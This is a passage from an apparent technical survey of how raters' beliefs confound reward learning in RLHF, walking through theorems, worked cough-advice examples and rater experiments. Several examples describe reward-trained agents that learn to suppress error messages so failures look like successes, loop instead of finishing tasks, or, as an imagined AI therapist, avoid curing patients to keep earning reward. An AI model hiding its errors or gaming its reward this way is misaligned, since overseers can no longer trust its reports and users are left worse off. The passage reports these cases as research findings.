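The theorem in which Lang and colleagues describe the ambiguity, their Theorem 5.2, uses one more piece of information. Their courses of events consist of steps, and the value of a course is the sum of the rewards for its steps, possibly with later steps counting for less. The theorem assumes that raters follow the logistic choice model exactly, that the company knows their beliefs and how noisy their choices are, and that data are unlimited. Another set of values $\tilde{G}$ then fits the choices as well as the true values $G$ if and only if

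$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ satisfies two conditions. Every row of the belief matrix must cancel it, and it must be possible to build it by adding up rewards for steps. The second condition can remove an ambiguity that the matrix alone would leave.

Lang and colleagues give an example in which an AI agent installs the programming language Python and then, if it chooses, a package called NumPy. The human sees only a log. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. The human's choices involving this log reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by how likely the human thinks each outcome is. But we can infer two more values from choices involving other logs: the penalty for a failed NumPy installation, and the total value of installing Python and then failing to install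 NumPy. Removing the penalty from that total gives the value of installing Python and stopping. The value of installing both then follows from the average, so no ambiguity remains.

In the other example, the agent installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, and can suppress error messages. A success with suppressed errors is a separate step, but the human can never tell it apart from an ordinary success, so its reward can't be worked out from any other log. The human's choices determine only the average of the two rewards. The reward for success with suppressed errors can therefore be arbitrarily high and still fit those choices, if the reward for an ordinary success is low enough. A company that knew the human's beliefs perfectly could still train the agent to hide its errors.

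To use known beliefs, a company would change one step of ordinary reward-model training. For each candidate set of rewards, it would use the belief matrix to calculate the scores the rater would give, predict the rater's choices from those scores, and adjust the rewards until the predictions matched the actual choices. Lang and colleagues tried this on the two installation examples, using simulated raters whose beliefs they had set themselves. The modified method found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find it. It failed in the fourth because of the ambiguity, and the researchers put one of the three successes down to luck, because their theory predicted an ambiguity there too. They also construct a case in which some values that fit the choices lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does, so correcting for beliefs is not guaranteed to help.

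### How accurate the beliefs must be

No company will know a rater's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues covers small errors. It assumes that the ambiguity is zero, that the assumed belief matrix is close enough to the true one, and that the company picks the values whose scores under the assumed beliefs come closest to the rater's actual scores. The error in the values is then at most

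$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot K$$

where $\rho$ (rho) bounds the error in the beliefs and $K$ depends on the true belief matrix. Halving the error in the beliefs halves this bound. The policy that looks best by the inferred values is then also nearly as good as the truly best one.

The factor $K$ can be very large, though, when the rows are almost too similar to separate the consequences, as the cough example shows. Suppose the optimist has compared A and B with either C or D. The company knows the scores exactly and fixes the zero point by setting a recovery after some trouble at 0.6. It also knows what the optimist believes about D, but it may be wrong about the risk the optimist sees in resting. That error would affect the row for A and, if the company uses C, the row for C.

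| Risk the company thinks the optimist sees | Untreated illness, using C | A under the true odds, using C | Untreated illness, using D | A under the true odds, using D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | −2.00 | 0.40 | −2.00 | 0.40 |
| 6% | −1.57 | 0.49 | −2.03 | 0.42 |
| 10% | −0.70 | 0.68 | −2.19 | 0.51 |
| 20% | −0.05 | 0.85 | −2.75 | 0.85 |

With response D, the company can mistake a belief of 5% for one of 10% and still correctly conclude that the user should see a doctor. With response C, the same mistake raises A above 0.6, so the company recommends rest. In the last row, the company assumes that the optimist knows the true odds, an error too large for the theorem's guarantee to cover. It then takes A's score of 0.85 at face value and recommends rest whichever response it uses.

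### Beliefs about a few features

The belief matrix grows quickly with the number of possible events. If ten things may or may not happen after a response, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a rater would need a probability for each. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider it unrealistic that people form such detailed beliefs, and suggest that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. The matrix then needs only one column per feature, and each entry is how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. A response's score is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by the value the rater puts on the feature.

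In one example, a company writes stories for a child called Alice. It knows that children care about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. It also knows how much of each Alice sees in four stories, which she scores −3, 1, 0 and 4. Each story gives one equation, and solving the four equations shows that Alice's values are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The company can use these values to score any new story. Three stories would be enough if the company also knew that children's values for scariness and moral lessons are always exact opposites.

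In another example, a reviewer scores four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The column for security holes then contains only zeros, so any value for them fits the reviewer's scores, including a large positive one. Adding a fifth piece with a hole that the reviewer notices solves the problem, even though the reviewer still misses the first one. Lang and Forré prove that the values can be recovered if the features of every possible course of events can be written as a weighted sum of what the rater believes about the examples shown. In particular, a rater has to notice every kind of harm at least once, though not every time it occurs. In the cough example, the rater must have seen some response that they thought might leave an illness untreated.

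The approach requires the company to know which features matter to the rater, how strongly the rater sees each one in every example, and how strongly each is actually present in whatever the company wants to score. It also assumes that the features' values add up. That would fail if a side effect were a minor nuisance to a healthy user but a disaster for someone already ill, unless the company treated the combination as a separate feature. For simplicity, the main theory also assumes that raters give scores directly. If raters make choices instead, the scores are known only up to a constant, and the result carries over only if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every example and every course of events.

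Lang and Forré relax the first requirement. The company can use a different set of features, as long as that set can express every combination of true values and rater's scores that the right set could, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using the internal activity of a capable language model, because researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns in it. The model would also have to miss what the rater misses, so they propose asking it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it.

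### Choosing when several values fit

A company that cannot remove the ambiguity still has to decide what to recommend. Most methods pick one of the fitting sets of values arbitrarily and proceed as if it were correct, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They propose working out how badly each option could turn out if the least favourable of the fitting values were true, and taking the option for which this worst case is mildest:

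$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\ \max_{u \in F}\ L(u, x)$$

Here $F$ is the set of utilities that fit the choices, and $L(u, x)$ is what the company loses by choosing option $x$ if the true utilities are $u$.

Suppose the company knows the optimist's beliefs but has only the choices between A and B, and is sure that an untreated illness is worth between −3.9 and −0.1. If it recommends A (rest), the worst case is −3.9, where A is worth 0.1 and the user loses 0.5 compared with B. If it recommends B (seeing a doctor), the worst case is −0.1, where A is worth 0.7 and the user loses 0.1 compared with A. Under the rule, the company should therefore recommend B. If it had instead picked arbitrarily among the sets of values that fit the choices, it might have chosen −0.1 and recommended rest.

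The company can also use the rule to measure how much it doesn't know. Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback, and suggest collecting more data when it is too high. In their small simulated example, an agent drives along a three-lane road, and a person has preferences among the objects on it. The true strength of the person's preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, it could still be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so even which of the two the person prefers is uncertain. The rule takes the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

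This rule can be too cautious because it ignores how plausible each set of values is. Suppose the company knows only that an untreated illness is no better than a recovery after some trouble, and sets no limit on how bad it could be. Recommending B can then lose the user at most about 0.25 in utility. But if the true risk is even slightly above the optimist's 5%, the possible loss from recommending A has no limit, because some utilities that fit the choices make an untreated illness arbitrarily bad. The rule would send everyone with a cough to the doctor even if the risk were 5.1%. Sensible limits on the utilities prevent this, but the company can't get those limits from the choices.

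### Who could fill in the matrix?

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs vary between people and that nobody has fully specified them. The company could assume that raters reason perfectly from the evidence, but it would still need to know what each rater expected of the model before seeing its response.

Asking raters is more promising, since people seem willing to state probabilities, but it would take considerable work. Even if three consequences were enough for every conversation, each row would need two probabilities, and a dataset the size of NVIDIA's, with at least three raters for each pair of responses, would need nearly half a million probabilities. The consequences would also have to be different for a question about a cough and a question about code.

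Stated probabilities are also rough. An optimist who rounds 5% up to 10% causes the error in the table above, which, of responses C and D, only D can withstand. Rounding down to zero is worse when the company has only C, because untreated illness then disappears from the matrix and the company can learn nothing about the utility of that outcome. Raters are most likely to round down to zero for rare disasters, where small differences in probability also matter most.

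A model standing in for a rater could answer half a million such questions cheaply. But the company would still have to check that the model's stated probabilities match the ones its choices reflect.

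## What can be recovered when the rater's beliefs are unknown?

A theorem from 2024 shows that a company can infer its raters' values without filling in the belief matrix, provided the raters see enough of what happens. To work out how much is enough, we need to consider what a rater might be scoring.

### Three accounts of a rater's score

Researchers who work with robots and games usually ask raters to compare short clips of behaviour. In a clip, an agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and takes an action $a_t$ in each state except the last. Each action earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which measures how good that step is in itself by the rater's values. Most methods assume that raters simply add up the rewards in the clip, a sum called the partial return:

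$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the weakness of this account with two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. The other was about to crash but escaped with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, while the first car has lost nothing so far, so the partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

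They propose that raters judge how close each action comes to the best one available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward the best policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total the agent can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The difference between them, called the advantage, is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The clip's score is

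$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t) \right]$$

The same sum with its sign changed is the regret.

A third account comes from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Their raters add up the rewards in the clip and then add whatever they expect to follow, which gives the bootstrapped return:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)}_{\text{rewards in the clip}} + \underbrace{V(s_T)}_{\text{expected later reward}}$$

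Here $V(s_T)$ is the rater's own estimate of later reward, and it may be badly wrong. If a scrape costs 1, a crash costs 50, and the rater sees the crash coming, the three accounts score the cars like this:

| Account | Car speeding towards the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Advantage | −50 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −50 | −1 |

The last two accounts give the same result for the cars but differ in how they treat luck. Suppose a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning. The bootstrapped return includes the prize. The advantage depends only on the decision, so the clip scores poorly because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

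Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return, but researchers have not settled on one model of how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) leaves bootstrapped return to future work, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) allows for either partial return or regret, and *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between those two.

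### Which accounts reveal the best policy?

Even a rater whose choices follow the partial return exactly may not reveal which policy is best. One reason, as in the cough example, is that a rater who never makes mistakes reveals only how they rank the outcomes. Knox and colleagues imagine an agent that can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The agent should gamble if the prize is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9, yet the rater makes the same choices in both cases.

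Another failure remains even if the rater's mistakes follow the logistic choice model. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But each step now gives a reward of 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

Regret avoids both problems. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action, so the highest-ranked clips together show the best actions in every state. Knox and colleagues use this to prove that unlimited comparisons identify the best policies, whether or not the rater makes random mistakes. In the gambling example, when the prize is worth 11, a rater who judges by regret prefers the gambling clip to the safe one even if the agent loses.

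The proof assumes that the rater knows which actions are best. In effect, the rater has already done the planning, and the company learns the plan from the rater's feedback. If the plan is based on a false belief, the company learns the wrong policy no matter how much data it collects.

### When a company mistakes an advantage for a reward

Companies usually fit reward models as if choices came from partial returns. If the choices really come from advantages, the fitted model estimates advantages, and the company then trains its policy using those estimates as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the estimates are exact, an agent that maximises its total reward still takes the best actions, because the best action in each state earns 0 and every other action earns a negative reward.

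In practice, estimated advantages contain errors, and comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the estimates' zero point. An agent that collects these estimates as rewards can repeat a loop of actions forever instead of finishing its task if the loop returns it to its starting point with a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to stop as soon as possible, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small simulated worlds, comparing an agent that used estimated advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Training on clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

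Raters who judge by bootstrapped return can cause a similar problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers raters who compare single steps from the same state. If the company assumes that these raters judge by partial return, the reward it learns for each state is the later value the rater expects from that state, plus a constant.

In Marklund and colleagues' main example, with illustrative numbers added, an agent takes 100 steps on average to get from an ordinary state to an unpleasant intermediate stage, where its reward is −1. It can stay there, or go on to a goal with a reward of 100 and start again. Repeating the cycle earns about 0.97 per step. But if the learned reward for the intermediate stage is 5, because the stage leads to the goal, then by the learned reward staying there earns 5 per step and repeating the cycle earns only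 about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of reward and later value has this effect in their example if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach.

They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive hand-washing, trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts. It could learn from them that getting a patient to resist washing for a minute is good. It might then keep asking for the same minute without building up to a cure, since a cured patient leaves and brings it no more reward. The raters have no false beliefs here, and they are right that a minute's resistance is a step towards recovery.

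Chatbots have largely avoided such loops because companies score each response separately rather than adding up the scores over a conversation. Knox and colleagues interpret this as choosing the response with the highest advantage, which is the right way to use an advantage. A company that added up the same scores over an agent's many steps would lose this protection.

### How goals can survive false beliefs

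Marklund and Van Roy begin with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly on a grid, with a reward of −1 for each step. In clip A the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge. In clip B it takes two steps and ends closer to the treasure. A always has the higher partial return because it has fewer steps. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end may well prefer B, but one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A.

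Suppose the grid does not wrap around, and the company interprets this last rater's choices as advantages. The company knows that the left edge leads nowhere, so it concludes that the rater wants the robot there. It could explain the choices better by interpreting them as bootstrapped returns. The rater may want the treasure as much as anyone, but have an estimate $V$ for the left edge that is too high.

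The company can test this by comparing clips that end in the same state. Their $V$ terms cancel, so any remaining preference must come from rewards within the clips. It can also compare a one-step clip with a clip containing only the state where that step ends. The first scores $r(s,a) + V(s')$ and the second scores $V(s')$, so the difference is $r(s,a)$, whatever the rater believes about the future.

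Marklund and Van Roy derive a general result from two axioms. Their first axiom concerns complete futures, which never end. It holds that some reward function expresses the rater's preferences between lotteries over such futures, with the rater preferring the lottery that has the higher expected total. (The totals may be infinite, so the formal version gives later rewards slightly less weight and lets that discount shrink to nothing.)

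The other axiom connects futures to clips. The rater imagines that after a clip the agent will follow some policy $\pi$ and the world will respond according to some rule $P$. If $L_{\pi,P}(h)$ is the lottery over futures that begin with clip $h$ and continue in this way, then

$$h \succeq h' \iff L_{\pi,P}(h) \succeq L_{\pi,P}(h')$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". Both $\pi$ and $P$ may be wrong. However, the rater must think that the effects of any clip eventually fade, so that the long-run frequency of each state does not depend on where the clip ended. A rater who thinks one clip leads to permanent health and another to permanent disability breaks this condition, because over an endless future the difference would be too large for any finite $V$ to express.

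By the Alignment Theorem, these axioms imply that some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips as bootstrapped returns. They also imply that in any such pair, $r$ alone expresses the rater's preferences between complete futures. The rater's beliefs can affect $r$ only by shifting it by the average reward the rater expects in the long run. This shift is the same at every step, so it does not change the ranking of futures that all go on forever. All other effects of the beliefs are in $V$, so the company can discard $V$, keep $r$, and plan with its own, better knowledge of the world.

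A simulation supported the theory. Two simulated raters wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, while the other thought the grid wrapped around, so it valued every corner highly. The method recovered the shared goal from either rater's choices between short clips, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when expected later reward was large compared with the rewards in the clips, and faster when all the clips ended in the same state.

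Recovery also depends on how the rater scores clips. The table shows whether a company that knows how the world works could learn the rater's goals from unlimited data.

| How the rater scores clips | Company assumes partial return | Company assumes advantage | Company assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
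| Advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The safest choice is to assume that the rater judges by bootstrapped return, but this doesn't help if the rater actually judges by advantage and has false beliefs. Such a rater ignores what the clip shows. If they believe that the grid wraps around, they give the robot credit for stepping left even when they see it bump into the wall. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return relies on beliefs only for what happens after the clip.

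### What a chat leaves out

In a chat, the clip consists of a prompt and a response, and any consequence, such as a recovery, an appointment or an untreated illness, comes after it ends. If the rater does not value the text for its own sake, the rewards within the clip add up to zero and only $V$ remains. $V$ is the same response score as before, in which beliefs and utilities appear only as products.

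The theorem still holds for whatever raters have seen, so the company could learn that the text has no value in itself. But it could not learn how bad an untreated illness is, because the theorem requires preferences between clips that include the states the rater cares about, and no clip includes an untreated illness. Marklund and Van Roy note that their results rely heavily on clips containing "not only actions but outcomes".

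The company can't make the $V$ terms cancel either, because "rest, you will be fine" and "see a doctor" leave the user in different situations. Finding out whether raters judge by advantage or by bootstrapped return doesn't help. For two responses to the same prompt, the two measures differ only by the value of the prompt, which is the same for both responses and so doesn't affect the comparison.

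The optimist and the stoic both prefer response A to response B 56% of the time, but longer clips that show the consequences would distinguish them. Suppose one clip shows response A followed by an easy recovery, and another shows response A followed by an untreated illness. Each clip shows whether the user became ill, so the raters' different beliefs about the risk of resting no longer affect their choices. The optimist, who values these consequences at 1 and −2, prefers the first clip 95% of the time. The stoic, who values them at 1 and 0.25, prefers it 68% of the time.

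AI agents fall in between. A coding agent's log may record that the program passed its tests, so the company could learn whether raters value passing tests for its own sake. The log will not include whether customers could use the program six months later.

### Would the simplest explanation do?

Choosing the simplest explanation of the ratings may not tell the company what the rater wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all the person's false beliefs and biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. Any reward function fits this policy when paired with a suitable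 planner, such as one that ignores $R$ and always does what this person does.

Some very strange pairs are also very simple. The person might want nothing and just happen to behave this way, might want only to do exactly what they do in each situation, or might want to do anything else and fail every time. Each explanation needs only a few words beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and by this measure all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

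They also show that reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The optimist wants users to be well and tends to pick the response they think is better. The reversed optimist wants users to be ill and tends to pick the response they think is worse for that purpose. Both prefer "rest, you will be fine", and their descriptions are about equally long.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the strange ones. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate and for wine. But if people's actions do come from goals and beliefs, a sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The strange explanations have to describe the behaviour too, and the shortest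 description might use those same goals and beliefs. This reply is weaker against the reversed explanation, because whether the company took users' health to be good or bad would then depend on a few characters of code.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how rational they are, and that observers can't get these assumptions from watching behaviour. People make such assumptions whenever they judge that someone has made a mistake. They mention one promising attempt to build these assumptions into a program, which starts by assuming that a person is roughly rational and then adjusts the planner to fit the person's systematic errors.

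The Alignment Theorem relies on an assumption of this kind, since it assumes that the rater prefers clips with better imagined futures, which rules out a rater who always picks the worst. It also uses clips that show results, and someone who only watches a person act may not have such clips. Ordinary RLHF rules out the reversed optimist too, because the logistic choice model assumes that people usually pick what they score higher. But the optimist and the stoic both fit that model perfectly, and neither is noticeably simpler.

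### How far behaviour narrows the possibilities

Someone's behaviour may limit what they could believe even when it doesn't determine their beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate such limits for AI systems. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its usual patients. Two in five of these patients have good blood pressure. Among them, the first treatment always works and the second works half the time.

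Now the AI has to treat people who all take another drug that gives them good blood pressure. It has never seen how the other three fifths of patients respond once their blood pressure improves, so its beliefs about them could be anything. It may think the first treatment will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and the second for anywhere from 20% to 80%. It could therefore expect the first treatment to do anywhere from 40 percentage points worse to 80 points better than the second, so an observer can't predict which one it will choose.

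If nine in ten of the usual patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would shrink to 90–100% and 45–55%, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose the first treatment. In general, let $z$ be the new condition and $Y$ the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. When the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment $d'$ if and only if some other treatment $d$ satisfies

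$$P_d(z)\,E_d[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d'}(z)\,E_{d'}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d'}(z)$$

The left side is the worst the AI could expect from $d$, and the right side is the best it could expect from $d'$. If no treatment passes this test, then each treatment is the AI's best choice under some view of the world that fits everything the observer has seen.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer can see the utilities and that the AI's beliefs are correct for its usual patients. A company studying human raters can't safely assume either. Even if it could, ratings of advice to ordinary patients might not be enough to predict what the same raters would recommend to heavy smokers.

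### One model for many raters

So far the company has been trying to understand one rater, but reward models usually combine the choices of many. Suppose all the raters share the utilities from the first cough example, in which an easy recovery is worth 10, a recovery after some trouble 8, and an untreated illness 0. Seven in ten raters think response A, "rest, you will be fine", carries a 10% risk of untreated illness, so they score it at 9. The other three are nurses who recognise a warning sign in the user's message. They put the risk at 60% and score A at 4. Everyone scores response B, "see a doctor", at 8.

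| | Share of raters | A's lead over B | How often they prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other raters | 70% | 1 | 73% |
| Nurses | 30% | −4 | 2% |
| Average lead | | −0.5 | |
| One model fitted to all | 100% | 0.07 | 52% |

On average, the raters' scores favour the doctor by 0.5, but the fitted model scores rest slightly higher. If the nurses are right, following the model leaves the user worse off by 4. Greater confidence among the nurses would hardly help. Even if they were certain that the user would be left with an untreated illness, raters would still choose A 51% of the time overall.

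*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives essentially this example for raters with different utilities. The arithmetic is the same for raters with different beliefs, because only the scores affect the choices. The nurses have too little influence because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a much stronger opinion barely changes how often someone picks a response. Aouad and colleagues prove that, for comparisons whose features follow a normal distribution, standard training weights each rater by how variable their choices are, so it gives less weight to the most confident raters.

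Hidden context is information that affects ratings but doesn't appear in the model's input. Here it is what each rater believes about coughs. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when there is hidden context, standard reward learning amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, a response ranks highly if raters often prefer it to the alternatives, even if they prefer it only slightly and other raters strongly object.

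The sign estimator fits the model differently, by choosing scores that put the preferred response first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of how large its lead is. Aouad and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their average utility if raters' differences from the average are symmetrical, meaning that raters who like a response more than average by a given amount are as common as those who like it less by the same amount. In simulations that did not impose this symmetry, using artificial raters modelled on real people, the estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences in 8% of cases, compared with 12% for standard training.

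The method would not help in the cough example, where the differences are far from symmetrical. Most raters are 1.5 above the average lead and the nurses are 3.5 below it. A narrow majority of choices favour rest, so the sign estimator would also rank rest higher. Aouad and colleagues note that no method can recover average utilities for every possible mix of raters.

Even the correct average would be unreliable here. When raters share utilities, averaging their scores gives the same result as averaging their beliefs, which here is a 25% risk. That estimate is too low if the nurses are right and too high if the others are.

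A company that recorded who gave each rating could fit a separate model to the nurses' choices, but it still wouldn't know why they disagree with the others. Their choices between A and B fit a 60% risk of an illness worth 0 just as well as a 10% risk of an illness worth −50. An average may be a fair compromise if the two groups have different values, but if they disagree about the risk, the company should find out who is right.

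## Do raters' expectations about later effects shape their judgments?

A rater's beliefs about later effects obscure their values only if the rater considers those effects when judging a response. If raters judged only the text on the screen, a company would not need to separate their predictions from their values, but it would learn only which responses read well. Most of the evidence that people do look ahead comes from video games, simulated robots and simulated cars, where researchers can work out what each action leads to.

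### An early sign in a racing game

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors read a short description of each task and compared video clips lasting one or two seconds. In the racing game Enduro, a program that drives at random rarely passes another car, so an algorithm that learns from the game's score struggles. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and a program trained on their choices did better than a standard algorithm trained on the score.

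The contractors may have preferred a car that was catching up because they expected it to overtake, or they may simply have liked the look of it. The researchers trained only one program per game on human choices, so chance could also have affected the results.

The fitted rewards are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem. On the robot tasks, the comparisons came from a computer program that had no expectations and always preferred the clip with the higher reward. Programs trained on 1,400 of these comparisons did slightly better than programs trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because reward learning "assigns positive rewards to all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward". A reward model can apparently pick up anticipated reward just because some behaviours and high rewards tend to occur together, so finding it there doesn't show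 that the raters anticipated anything.

### Choices about a delivery van

A better test is to compare how well each account of a rater's score predicts people's choices. Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare clips of a delivery van moving around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each step cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, coins added a dollar, and roadblocks subtracted one. Participants read these rules and drove the van themselves on practice maps before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

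Regret, which measures how far the van's actions fell short of the best ones, predicted these choices better than partial return, the money earned within the clip. The average loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what people actually chose, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual choices, so even regret left most of the variation unexplained.

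The researchers also looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in money earned. In these pairs, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to finish, with a rank correlation of 0.3. So people considered where the van ended up as well as what it earned on the way.

These participants had just learned the payoffs and how the van moved, so they were unlikely to have false beliefs about either. The study shows that people use expectations they have been taught, but it is weaker evidence about raters who have to form their own. The results also don't distinguish regret from bootstrapped return, which adds expected later reward to the reward in the clip. In a task without chance events, like this one, the two differ only in whether the van's starting prospects count, and the researchers combined the start and the finish in a single measure.

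### Changing what people expect of a car

Dandekar and colleagues, in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tried to change raters' expectations directly. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group watched no video.

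Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new clips, knowing that their choices were meant to improve a self-driving car. All the clips showed legal driving. Within each pair, the car followed the same route for the same length of time, but in one clip it drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for example, the car either overtook a slow vehicle on a single-lane road or stayed behind it. Neither clip showed an accident, so a participant who worried about one had to imagine it.

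The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group. Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would have the stronger preference for cautious driving about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

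Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the good drive). With only 46 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. It shows that the two videos had different effects, but not whether the crash made people more cautious, the good drive made them less cautious, or both.

It is also uncertain whether the videos worked by changing beliefs. A crash video could make an accident seem more likely or feel worse, and either change would favour the cautious clip, the same ambiguity as with the optimist and the stoic. After the videos, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and had the language model GPT-4 rate the answers for how safe they made the car sound. Ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash, which suggests that these participants did think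 less of the car's abilities. But for each pair of clips, the researchers asked for a preference, a level of confidence and a reason, and did not ask participants to estimate the probability of a crash.

### The answers left out

The result also depends on which answers Dandekar and colleagues kept. They removed everyone who failed either of two attention checks, which left 146 people. In these checks, one car drove normally and the other hit a guardrail or ran a red light. To pass, participants had to strongly prefer the normal driving and report being extremely confident. The researchers then analysed only the answers that the remaining participants gave with extremely high confidence, and averaged these for each person.

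They argue that low confidence in online surveys often means that someone has stopped paying attention, especially when each question requires watching two videos. This is plausible, and excluding careless answers would normally make a real effect easier to see.

Participants reported their confidence after watching the first video, which may have affected how sure they felt. For example, someone might prefer the cautious clip in eight of the 15 pairs whichever video they had seen, but feel certain only about those eight after the crash and only about the other seven after the good drive. The filter would then produce opposite averages from identical choices. Nobody is likely to be this extreme, but a milder version could account for part of a small effect. The video would still have influenced people's judgments, but by changing how sure they were rather than which clip they preferred. Analysing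 every answer from the participants who passed the checks would help to separate these explanations.

The researchers describe their analysis as conservative because they strictly corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons. That correction guards against chance findings but doesn't address selection. They also dropped four people at random from each of the two larger groups to make all three the same size, which their statistical test doesn't require.

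### What a mistaken belief can cost

Regret assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after each action. In the belief-based model that Dandekar and colleagues propose, raters instead imagine the agent following some policy $b$, which may be clumsy. Leaving out the smaller weight that the full version gives to later steps, a clip's score is the same sum of advantages as before, with $b$ in place of the best policy:

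$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ Q^b(s_t, a_t) - V^b(s_t) \right]$$

Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long road inland. A rater who imagines a perfect driver prefers the cliff road. If the trained car turns out to be imperfect, the rater has taught it to take a road that it will sometimes drive off. A rater who underestimates how well the trained car will drive prefers the inland road, and the car wastes time. The ideal rater imagines the best driver that training on the available comparisons could produce, rather than a perfect driver or the car in the clip.

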